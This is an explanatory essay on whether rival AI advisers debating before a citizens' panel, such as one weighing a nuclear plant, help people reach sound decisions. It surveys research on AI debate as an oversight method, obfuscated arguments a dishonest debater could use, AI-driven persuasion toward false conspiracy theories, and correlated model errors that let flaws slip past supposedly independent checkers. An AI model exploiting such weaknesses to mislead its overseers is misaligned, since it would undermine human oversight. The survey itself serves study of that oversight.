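In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed when a decision-maker can rely on advisers who have a stake in the decision. In their model, advisers can withhold facts but can't invent them, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they show.

Suppose a panel is choosing how many reactors to build and would choose four if it knew everything. One adviser wants as many as possible and the other as few as possible, so whichever way the panel errs, one of them has a reason to correct it. If the panel is leaning towards five because it hasn't heard what dismantling costs, the anti-nuclear adviser gains by providing the figures. If it is leaning towards three because it hasn't heard how much gas the reactors would replace, the pro-nuclear adviser gains by telling it.

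With a single adviser, panel members can reach the fully informed decision only if they are suspicious enough to assume that anything the adviser leaves out would hurt the adviser's case. With two opposed advisers, they can reach it even if they take what they are shown at face value. But this requires the advisers' interests to conflict over every mistake the panel might make. Advocates for nuclear power and gas, for example, both gain if nobody mentions wind, so neither has a reason to bring it up.

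Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the advisers already know the facts. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that opposed advocates will also search harder for the facts than one neutral investigator would. Suppose a government can't observe how hard an investigator works, so it pays only when the findings change its policy. A search for evidence in favour of a plant succeeds 60% of the time, and so does a search for evidence against it. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the policy doesn't change.

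A neutral investigator who searches only one side gets paid 60% of the time. One who searches both sides gets paid when exactly one search succeeds, or 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The investigator therefore earns more by stopping after one side or hiding the second finding. If the government instead hires two advocates and pays each when the decision goes its way, an advocate who searches wins 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and one who doesn't search never wins. Both will search if the fee is high enough.

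The numbers are only an illustration. An AI adviser doesn't get tired of searching, but if its developer has trained it to give clear recommendations, it might have a similar reason to stop once it has found one.

### When claims are cheap and checking is expensive

Both theories assume evidence that nobody can forge. An AI system can write a plausible false claim about reactor costs in a second, and a panel member might need a day to check it. Until then, the other adviser's correction is just another unverified claim. Economists call statements cheap talk when they take no effort or money to make and the listener can't verify them. In the standard models, a listener who doesn't know which speaker to trust should ignore both.

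Most people can judge evidence, but imperfectly. In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) model a court that chooses between two parties' explanations of the same evidence. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ measure how well the two explanations fit the evidence, the first wins with probability *L*₁^λ / (*L*₁^λ + *L*₂^λ), where λ is the court's skill at telling which fits better. An explanation that fits half as well as its rival wins half the time if λ is 0, a third of the time if λ is 1, and one time in nine if λ is 3.

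With a perfect court, both parties offer the explanation that fits best, because any exaggeration lets the opponent win with something more plausible. With an imperfect court, a party gains by exaggerating, because although it wins less often, it gets more when it wins. When the parties exaggerate unequally, the average decision is biased towards the one whose account is less likely and more extreme. The same holds if the court settles on something between the two accounts instead of picking a winner, as a panel seeking a compromise might. The bias shrinks as the court becomes more skilled or sees more evidence.

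### The proposal for AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied the idea to AI in 2018 in the paper *AI safety via debate*. They wanted a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, a person decides which gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

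When two systems debate, the judge only has to check the point they disagree on. If one argues that a plant will pay for itself and the other disputes only the assumed interest rate, they can narrow the debate to a single number for the judge to check. In theory, if both systems argue as well as possible, a judge can settle much harder problems this way than by checking one system's complete argument.

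In their first experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. But the debaters couldn't fake a pixel, so Milgrom and Roberts's assumption was built into the experiment.

Written arguments are easier to abuse. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent an impossible amount of computation to find. An adviser might, for example, present a huge cost model that contains a mistake. The opponent may be sure the result is wrong but unable to show where the mistake is. The paper proposes new debate rules that let the honest side win with about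 as much computation as its opponent, under certain assumptions about how stable the arguments are. This mathematical result doesn't show whether a panel could follow such a debate.

### Human experts who are free to lie

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested competition under conditions where, in theory, it shouldn't work. They gave 324 American students maths problems from a college entrance test, each with two possible answers, and paid 50 cents for a right answer and took away 50 cents for a wrong one. For each problem, two students acted as experts and saw the solution. One expert earned money when the other students got it right, and the second expert earned money when they got it wrong. Everyone knew this, but nobody knew which expert was which, and both could lie.

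Hearing both experts raised the other students' chance of a right answer by about 14 percentage points, although the margin of error is just wide enough to include no effect. The experts could lie without penalty, so the students should have ignored their answers. The gain came from problems on which both experts gave the true answer, where the chance rose by 37 points. Students seem to have assumed that experts who agree are telling the truth. This worked because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

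Other changes helped more. A $1 fine for lying raised the chance of a right answer by 51 points, about as much as a $5 fine did. Checking the experts' answers half the time and replacing any false ones raised it by 23 points, or by 46 points if an expert caught lying also lost a dollar. When the experts could give reasons and reply to each other, the gain was 44 points, even though the hostile expert then lied every time. The students could apparently tell which reasons were sound.

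In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used the same experiments to find out who benefits, splitting the students by their maths scores. When two competing experts gave no reasons, the stronger half earned an estimated 19 cents per problem and the weaker half 7 cents. The weaker students had earned 9 cents without experts, so competition alone didn't help them. The best of this "unsophisticated" half had outscored 87% of test-takers nationally, so a random panel would include many people who found the problems harder.

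Reasons raised the weaker students' earnings to between 24 and 27 cents. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that this closed the gap, because the difference was no longer statistically significant. That is generous, since in one version of the experiment the gap was still 11 cents, down from 12.

The results for easy and hard problems are more worrying.

| What students received | Earnings per easy problem | Earnings per hard problem |
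|---|---|---|
| No experts | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Two experts' answers | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Two experts' answers and reasons | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| Two experts' answers, with a $1 fine for lying | $0.44 | $0.36 |

The experts' reasons helped a lot on easy problems but added nothing on hard ones. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons given on hard problems were too difficult to follow, or that the experts just accused each other of lying. A nuclear panel's questions about reactor financing are probably closer to the hard problems. If so, the fine is the more promising remedy. Organisers can't fine an AI system, but they could check a random sample of each adviser's claims during a break and read out the false ones to the whole panel.

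Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, found no clear benefit from a second expert. In each round, two experts saw a number between −100 and 100, and a third person had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One expert earned more if the guess was positive and the other if it was negative. They could misreport the number, but bigger lies cost them more. The third person knew what each expert wanted but received only the reported numbers, without reasons.

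People guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one sender and 74.0% of the time with two. With two senders, they were right 95% of the time when both reports had the same sign, but only 49% of the time, about chance, when the signs differed. The second sender mainly added expense, roughly doubling the total cost of lying per group.

The two sets of experiments are largely consistent. People learn when opponents agree or when they can follow the opponents' reasons, but they learn very little from two experts who simply contradict each other. Rival AI advisers will contradict each other about the plant itself, because organisers have told them to, but they may agree on many individual facts. When an adviser concedes a point against its own side, members have good reason to believe that point, unless both systems make the same mistake. Organisers could have the advisers write a joint list of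 agreed facts before the debate, a step that would also have saved time in South Korea.

### Two AI systems before human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer the experimenters assigned it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, did this with 121 factual claims about Covid-19, including one that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. They recruited 68 Americans online as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind. In each session they said whether a claim was true, questioned one copy of GPT-4o (in consultancy) or two (in debate) over three rounds, and answered again. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

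Debate raised the share of right answers from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, the share fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream beliefs did much better with debate than with consultancy (71% against 56%). Sceptical judges also did somewhat better with debate (69% against 64%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of the judges who had started with the right answer still had it at the end. In debates, 12% to 20% of the judges who had started with the right answer ended up with the wrong one, depending on how confident they had been.

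The average for consultancy combines two very different situations. According to the breakdown that Rahman and colleagues published, judges were right about 84% of the time when their lone adviser argued for the truth and about 37% of the time when the adviser argued for a falsehood. With debate, judges were right 70% of the time. On these figures, a lone adviser would beat debate if it argued for the truth more than about seven times in ten. A panel with good reason to trust its adviser would therefore be right less often if it added an opponent. Debate is worthwhile when nobody can tell in advance whether the adviser is honest, because it limits the harm a dishonest one can do.

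GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are better at arguing for both right and wrong answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar test with Claude Opus 4.5. Their 507 participants judged claims about obscure topics in science and technology, including the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person in the debate group read one finished debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy in this group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a lone adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

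The newer model therefore produced the same pattern, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing. The group had about 90 people, so its final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Carro and colleagues also point out that earlier experiments found a benefit when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly. So some of debate's benefit may come from having two systems find and quote the relevant passages. That would still be useful to a panel with thousands of pages of planning documents to read.

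Taking a vote among several judges helped too. After reading debates, small groups reached the right answer by majority vote 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes, and accuracy stayed practically the same (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Panels talk for much longer than that, but organisers could record each member's opinion straight after a debate, before the most confident speakers influence it.

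Debaters can also sway judges with tricks of presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side devices such as jargon or extra length, and verdicts moved 8.6 points towards that side. However, they had kept only debates in which the devices swayed an AI judge.

### Is the truth easier to argue?

If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, the honest side should win more debates as both systems improve. Otherwise, the system that argues better will increasingly win, whether or not it is honest. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that an influential early debate experiment gave the truth a built-in advantage, so its results may not apply to other kinds of questions.

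The consultancy sessions in the Covid-19 study offer weak evidence that lone advisers are more persuasive when they argue for the truth. Advisers arguing for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while those arguing for a falsehood persuaded 51% of the judges who had started out right. But these were different judges considering different claims, so the comparison is loose.

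A more direct test is to have the same model argue for and against the same kind of claim. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as somewhat stronger.

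The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a conspiracy theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. This was partly because in 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. The instruction is easy to add, and organisers should give it to both rival advisers. But it won't stop them from selecting facts that favour their side, since in the first experiment the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points.

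Newer models varied a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people further when it promoted a theory (23.2 points) than when it debunked one (17.1), while Gemini 3 Pro moved them further when it debunked one (25.3) than when it promoted one (16.1). GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and people who talked with it believed them less afterwards even when it was told to promote them. Such refusals are welcome when there is only one adviser, but in a debate they could leave one side without an advocate.

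These participants heard one advocate at a time, so the experiments can't show how well an immediate reply counters a lie. The closest evidence comes from the end of the first experiment, when a second conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging for debate, since the correction worked when it addressed specific claims. But the researchers had told participants that the first model misled them, and in a real debate each side will accuse the other of misleading the judge.

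An adviser arguing for the truth may therefore have little advantage in a single speech. The advantage may be larger in a reply, provided the adviser finds the flaw in the rival's argument and the audience can follow the explanation. The maths problems suggest that when questions are hard, the audience is more likely to fail at its part than the adviser is.

### Questions without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could count right answers because they already knew them. Citizens' panels rarely debate such questions. Both advisers can look up what the country's last reactor cost, but it will be 15 years before anyone knows the cost of the next one. A panel may also have to decide whether lower emissions justify putting the plant next to a particular village, and an experimenter could not mark any answer to that as right or wrong.

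Before the panel meets, organisers could test debate on past forecasts. The advisers would debate the cost of reactors that are now finished, using only what people knew when construction began, and organisers would check whether outsiders predict the cost better after a debate than after hearing one adviser. The models' training data may include the outcomes of those projects, so organisers would need to choose obscure ones or disguise them. Good results would give some reason to trust debate about the new plant's cost, but no reason to trust debate about the village.

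The original argument for debate is much weaker on questions of value, because two advocates can disagree about the village without either of them lying, so there may be no falsehood to expose. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of AI systems trained with AI judges, warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones when there is no objective truth to check against. Human judges might have the same difficulty.

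*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) examined debates on questions with no established answer. The researchers recorded which position each model favoured, then had it argue for or against that position. Models were more persuasive when defending the position they favoured. If two copies of one model argue about the plant, the side the model already favours may therefore have an advantage unrelated to the evidence. Members would find this hard to notice, because in direct comparisons the arguments *against* a model's own position got higher ratings for quality, especially for clarity and relevance. Models also tended to prefer positions that suited the judge they were addressing, so organisers should assign the sides rather than let the advisers choose.

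Debate can still help with values in more modest ways. An opponent can point out that a proposal to protect the village would move the plant next to another one, or that someone who opposes the reactor on safety grounds hasn't considered deaths from air pollution. Many disagreements that look like disputes about values rest partly on such facts. Organisers could have the advisers debate the factual points first and state which ones remain in dispute, before either recommends a decision. They can then test whether each member can explain the best case for the side she rejects. Such a test cannot show that she has given the village the right weight, and if a panel splits 60 to 40 after a debate, the reason may be that the majority's side had the better advocate.

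## What happens when one side has the more persuasive advocate?

Organisers who fear that the better advocate will win usually give both sides equal time, but this does not equalise their influence on the panel. In framing experiments, criminal courts and debates between AI systems, the side with the stronger argument or the better-prepared advocate has kept an advantage even though the audience heard both sides.

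### Strong and weak frames

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested unequal arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They randomly assigned people to 17 conditions, then asked them about a proposal to limit urban growth. The conditions differed in which frames people read, how often they read them, and whether they read one side or both.

Chong and Druckman had first asked other people to rate possible frames, then picked a strong and a weak one for each side. The strong frames were preserving open space (in favour) and economic costs (against). The weak frames were that limiting growth would build stronger communities (in favour) and that the proposal was too complicated for voters to judge (against).

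On a scale from 0 to 1, predicted support was 0.57 among people who read no frame, 0.70 after the strong favourable frame and 0.40 after the strong opposing one. The weak frames had no effect, even when repeated. When people read both strong frames, the two largely cancelled out, but a strong frame outweighed a weak one. A nuclear panel that gives each camp five hours therefore does little to help a camp whose arguments all sound weak.

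A frame counted as strong in this experiment if people found it convincing, but a convincing frame isn't necessarily a good argument. Chong and Druckman warned in a review published the same year that strong frames can rest on exaggeration or lies. A good argument can also be unconvincing. For example, the best argument against a reactor might concern the interest rate in the builder's cost model, and most people would probably rate it as weak.

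Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 framing experiments. Frames had medium-sized effects on political attitudes overall, but only small ones in the more realistic experiments, where people read competing frames. By the usual rule of thumb, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation and a small one about a fifth, so an opposing frame may remove more than half of the effect. This is encouraging for the use of rival advisers, but organisers can't use an average over many pairs of frames to predict what will happen with a pair in which one frame is much more persuasive. Even a small effect could be about five points on a 100-point scale, enough to decide a close vote.

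Unevenly matched advocates seem to be common outside the laboratory. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied ballot campaigns on growth and conservation in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona. They argue that two-sided discussion can offset framing in theory, but that real campaigns often don't provide it because one side has more money or a better organisation. Even in a contested campaign, framing can shift opinion when the opponents' resources are unequal. A panel's organisers can give both camps equal time, but one camp may have a far better AI system.

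### Murder defendants and their lawyers

Courts should be better able than any other institution to neutralise a difference in persuasiveness between advocates. They have rules of evidence, experienced judges and months of preparation, and they have had much longer than citizens' panels to learn how to hear two sides.

Comparing the results of good and bad lawyers can mislead, because the lawyers may have had different kinds of clients. Philadelphia's way of assigning lawyers happens to avoid this problem. Since April 1993, the city has assigned every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to its public defenders, and the others to private lawyers appointed by judges. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rotation to compare the two groups, which faced the same courts and included 3,157 defendants from 1994 to 2005.

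Of the defendants first assigned to private lawyers, 26.2% received a life sentence, compared with 19.5% of those first assigned to public defenders. This 6.7-point gap understates the difference between the lawyers, because many defendants switched. At a later hearing, public defenders represented 59.2% of the defendants first assigned to them and 15.5% of those first assigned to private lawyers. The rotation therefore changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants. Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 points for those defendants. After adjusting for age, criminal record and other differences, Anderson and Heaton estimated that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, or 62%.

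Public defenders also reduced the expected time in prison by 24%, or about two and a half years. The estimated 19% reduction in murder convictions is less certain, because it depends on the adjustments and would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The share of defendants found guilty of at least one charge hardly differed. In 89 cases with two defendants, one represented by a public defender and the other by a private lawyer, courts acquitted 25 of the public defenders' clients of all charges, compared with 16 of the private lawyers' clients.

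Anderson used to work for the public defenders' organisation, but he did not control the rotation or the court records. Studies of less serious crimes had similar results. Abrams and Yoon found that among randomly assigned public defenders in Nevada, each extra year of experience reduced sentences by 1.7%. Iyengar found that federal public defenders obtained sentences 16% shorter than appointed lawyers did.

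These results don't show which sentences were correct. The public defenders may have saved people from unjust life sentences, or they may have won overly light sentences for guilty people. Persuasion in court also doesn't explain the whole difference, because more of the defenders' clients pleaded guilty (38.4% against 28.1%), and the defenders may have been better at judging when to bargain.

The public defenders' advantage probably came more from preparation than from eloquence. They worked in pairs, with investigators and a budget for expert witnesses, whereas an appointed lawyer typically received a flat fee and needed a judge's approval to pay an expert. Equal speaking time for the AI advocates briefing a panel is therefore not enough if one has spent a week searching planning documents and the other has only its training to draw on. Organisers should give both the same documents, search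 tools and computing budget.

### Unequal AI advocates

How well AI advocates do against people depends a lot on the model. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. In each debate, one speaker argued for a motion and the other against it over six turns. Five people judged each debate without knowing which speaker was the model.

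The model won only 51.2% of the time, but it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score, so a side represented by one of the weaker human debaters would still have been at a disadvantage. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity and confidence, but the same on evidence, originality and most other aspects of substance. Their opinions also tended to shift towards the side they thought had won.

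By early 2026 the leading models had become much more persuasive than elite debaters in written conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a campaign or lobbying firm with the most capable AI could now beat opponents who have a stronger case. If the reactor builder can afford such a model and the villagers near the site can't, giving both sides equal time will do little to help the villagers.

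Models also differ from each other. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Every model argued both positions, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. An AI system, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

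Equal word limits did not make AI models equally likely to win debates. When both debaters wrote their turns simultaneously, OpenAI's o3 won 61% of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researchers identified each model's favoured position by asking it the same questions several times and in different words, and they kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. All four models did better when they argued for the position they favoured, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest drops when they had to argue against it.

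The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that some of the dilemmas were easy, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. Any model will favour refusing the bribe, and refusing is easier for anyone to defend. The AI judge may also have shared the debaters' opinions, since it chose the same position in about 85% of the simultaneous debates on a question, whichever debater argued for it. Human judges might not reward the models' favoured positions in the same way.

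The order of speaking mattered too. In some debates, the second speaker could read the first's latest argument before answering. If order made no difference, the second speaker should have won about 145 of the 290 debates between each pair of models, but it won far more in five of the six pairs. The second speaker can answer all three of its opponent's turns, but the first can't answer the second's last turn. Having both advocates write each turn before either sees the other's removes this advantage, and Carro and colleagues chose that format for their later experiment with human judges. A panel could easily use this format with AI advocates, though members might find the exchange less lively.

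A single model can be a better advocate for one side than for the other. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on the 2024 and 2025 elections, models made more inaccurate claims when they supported candidates on the political right, in all three countries studied. The models may have learned this pattern from their training texts. A debate between two copies of the same model would have been uneven, because the copy supporting the right would have made more errors for its opponent to expose. If nobody had exposed them, voters on one side would have received worse information.

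### How much of the advantage survives a reply?

Suppose the AI system arguing for the nuclear plant would move members 12.9 points on a 100-point scale if they heard it alone, and the system arguing against would move them 8.3 points. If the effects add, hearing both would move members 4.6 points towards the plant. If members' initial opinions follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, the share above 50 would rise from half to about 57%. A tied panel would then approve the plant, even though every member had heard both sides for equally long.

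But experiments on AI persuasion typically measure each advocate alone, so adding their effects to predict the result of a debate is only an assumption. An advocate facing an opponent has to spend some of its time on rebuttal, and part of what it says will be rebutted. The net effect could therefore be quite different from the sum of the separate effects.

| How the effects combine | Net pull towards the plant |
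|---|---|
| They add | 4.6 points |
| Each advocate loses half its effect when it faces an opponent | 2.3 points |
| The stronger advocate removes half of its opponent's effect and loses a quarter of its own | 5.5 points |
| Members disregard the weaker advocate | 12.9 points |

The framing research doesn't settle which row is right. Without any frame, support in Chong and Druckman's study was 0.57. One strong frame raised it by 0.13 and the opposing one lowered it by 0.17. If those effects add, support among people who read both should be 0.53, which is close to the unframed level and fits their finding that the two roughly cancelled. Their weak frames had no effect on their own, so there was nothing to add or subtract. Effects don't seem to add within one side, because repeating a frame mattered much less than its quality.

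Organisers could test whether their own advocates' effects add together by recruiting people from outside the panel and randomly assigning them to four groups. One group would hear neither advocate, one only the advocate for the plant, one only the advocate against it, and one both. If the shift in the last group differs from the sum of the shifts in the two groups that hear one advocate, the effects don't add. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 500 people per group, assuming that individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. Organisers who only want to know how far the complete debate moves people need just the first and last groups, with half as many people in each.

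### Making the advocates more equal

The simplest remedy is to use the same model on both sides. Neither camp can then gain by buying a better one, and a mismatch like o3's 80% win rate against Gemini can't arise. However, the two copies share any leaning the model has, and judges can still reach the wrong answer when the debaters are equal. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, minorities switched to the majority view more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. With more varied panels, the pattern reversed.

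Equal limits on length and speed are also easy to impose. They removed AI's lead over coached human debaters in the British experiments, so they are particularly useful when one side uses a human advocate and the other uses an AI system. They helped much less in the contests between models, where o3 won most of its debates under the same word limit as its opponents. A limit may also favour the case that is simpler to state. "The plant will not burn coal" takes six words, while explaining how a delay increases interest payments may take a hundred.

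Organisers can learn more by swapping the sides and repeating the debate before different people. Say that system A argues for the plant and system B against it, and the audience moves 7 points towards the plant. With the roles reversed, another audience moves 1 point away from it. If the strength of the case and the skill of the systems simply add, the case is worth *c* points and A's extra skill *s* points:

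*c* + *s* = 7 and *c* − *s* = −1

So *c* is 3 and *s* is 4. The case for the plant is slightly more persuasive, but most of the shift in the first debate came from having the better advocate. On a panel, half the tables could hear each arrangement, so A's skill would help both sides equally on average. But with only 50 members in each half, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about eight points. Organisers would need a larger group of people from outside the panel to measure the systems' skill reliably.

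Swapping sides doesn't remove a leaning that both systems share. If that leaning makes A and B each 2 points more persuasive when they argue for the plant, the calculation includes those 2 points in the strength of the case and gives 3 when the real value is 1.

Finally, organisers can test the advocates in advance and adjust them until they are equally strong. Chong and Druckman pretested their frames and could have matched them exactly. Matching strength is appropriate in a framing experiment, where nobody has to decide whether a city should limit its growth, but it creates a serious problem in a real deliberation.

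### When one side has the better case

Suppose a test audience hears the complete debate and moves ten points against the plant. The organisers could shorten the opponents' arguments, or give them a weaker model, until the next audience doesn't move. This would be fair if the opponents had simply been more fluent. But if they had won because the builder's last three plants opened late and well over budget, the organisers would have created false balance by suppressing the most useful information the panel could get. The organisers can't tell from the ten-point shift alone which of these happened.

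They can avoid part of the problem by testing the advocates on other subjects. Carro and colleagues rated their debaters with a version of Elo, the chess rating system. A debater rated *d* points above its opponent should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their debates. In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of about 111 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about −88, so o3 should win 76% of the debates between them.

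A panel's organisers could require that neither advocate be expected to win more than 55% of debates on unrelated questions, with each arguing both sides. This allows a gap of about 35 rating points. None of the six pairs in the study would have qualified. Organisers would then not adjust the debate about the plant, even if it turned out lopsided. They would still be assuming that an advocate who is good at moral dilemmas is equally good at reactor finance, and a camp could beat the test by tuning its model for one subject. The organisers should therefore run the models themselves and choose test questions close to energy policy.

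Raters could also score substance separately from style, as they did for Belluzzo and colleagues. A system that scores higher on clarity and confidence but not on evidence probably owes its success to persuasive skill. But good presentation may lead people to rate evidence more highly. Also, in the debates on moral dilemmas, the arguments that an AI system rated as clearer did not tend to win. These scores are therefore more useful for spotting a problem than for deciding how much to weaken an advocate.

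The Philadelphia example suggests that it is usually better to strengthen the weaker advocate than to weaken the stronger one. The appointed lawyers needed investigators of their own, and taking the public defenders' investigators away would not have made the city's trials fairer. Likewise, if the villagers' advocate does badly in a rehearsal, organisers could give it more preparation time, an expert to consult or a better model before rehearsing again. The panel would hear both cases closer to their best. If one side still shifted people's views further after several rounds of help, organisers would have more reason to think that its case was more convincing.

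A convincing case can still be wrong, even when the advocates are equally skilled. If the villagers' best point were about the interest rate, they would be at a disadvantage because most people find interest rates dull. Independent specialists could check the cost model and tell the panel how much the interest rate changes the price of electricity. But no specialist can say how much the loss of the village should count, and on that question the side with the more moving story may win.

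## What if rival AI advisers share the same errors or the same maker?

Two copies of one model are equally strong advocates, but they also have the same blind spots. Suppose the builder's cost estimate for a nuclear plant assumes that the reactor will run 95% of the time. If the opposing adviser fails to recognize this as optimistic, it won't challenge the figure. An adviser may also leave an error uncorrected because correcting it wouldn't help its own side. Advisers for nuclear power and gas, for example, both benefit from an inflated forecast of electricity demand, so neither has a reason to correct it.

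### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Say that each adviser misses a given flaw with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their misses are correlated, the probability is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each adviser's probability of missing the flaw and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 if the advisers always miss the same flaws. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss the flaw 12% of the time (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). In a debate with 25 such flaws, an average of three would get past both advisers instead of one. Once the first adviser has missed a flaw, the second also misses it 60% of the time, compared with 20% if they were independent.

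The formula applies to honest mistakes, which an adviser corrects if it notices them. If an adviser knowingly uses a misleading figure, the panel depends on the opponent alone to catch it, and the opponent misses it 20% of the time.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Some wrong answers would probably tempt anyone, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the models work alike. Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models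 with similarly capable ones from other developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better AI answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly higher than in the example above. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

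Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 wrong. The correlations between pairs of models predicted fewer than half as many such failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. That is more encouraging for debate than for voting, because a lone adviser with the right answer can explain it, although the panel still has to believe that adviser over the others.

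A point that both sides accept is one of the most useful signals in a debate, but shared errors make it less reliable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models and found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors in estimating rough quantities. At that correlation, 30 estimates from different models contain about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. If two advisers agree on what the reactor will cost, a human specialist should therefore check the figure before it goes on a list of agreed facts.

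How strongly two models' errors correlate depends on the models and the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error patterns of most of the models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Organisers would have to test their own pair of advisers on questions like the panel's.

There is also less evidence about open-ended writing, which is what advocates do. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent claim that models converge on the same ideas and concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish it. Changing the prompt alone also made the answers more varied. None of these studies tested models debating each other. A model that gets a cost question wrong on its own might still find the weak point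 in that answer when told to attack it, but the instruction can't supply a fact that neither adviser has learned.

### Why the advisers may be silent about the same things

Advisers can share a blind spot because their developers train them on much of the same public text. If that text mostly repeats builders' cost estimates and contains almost nothing about the village next to the site, models from rival companies will have the same gaps. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity between models partly to their similar designs and training methods.

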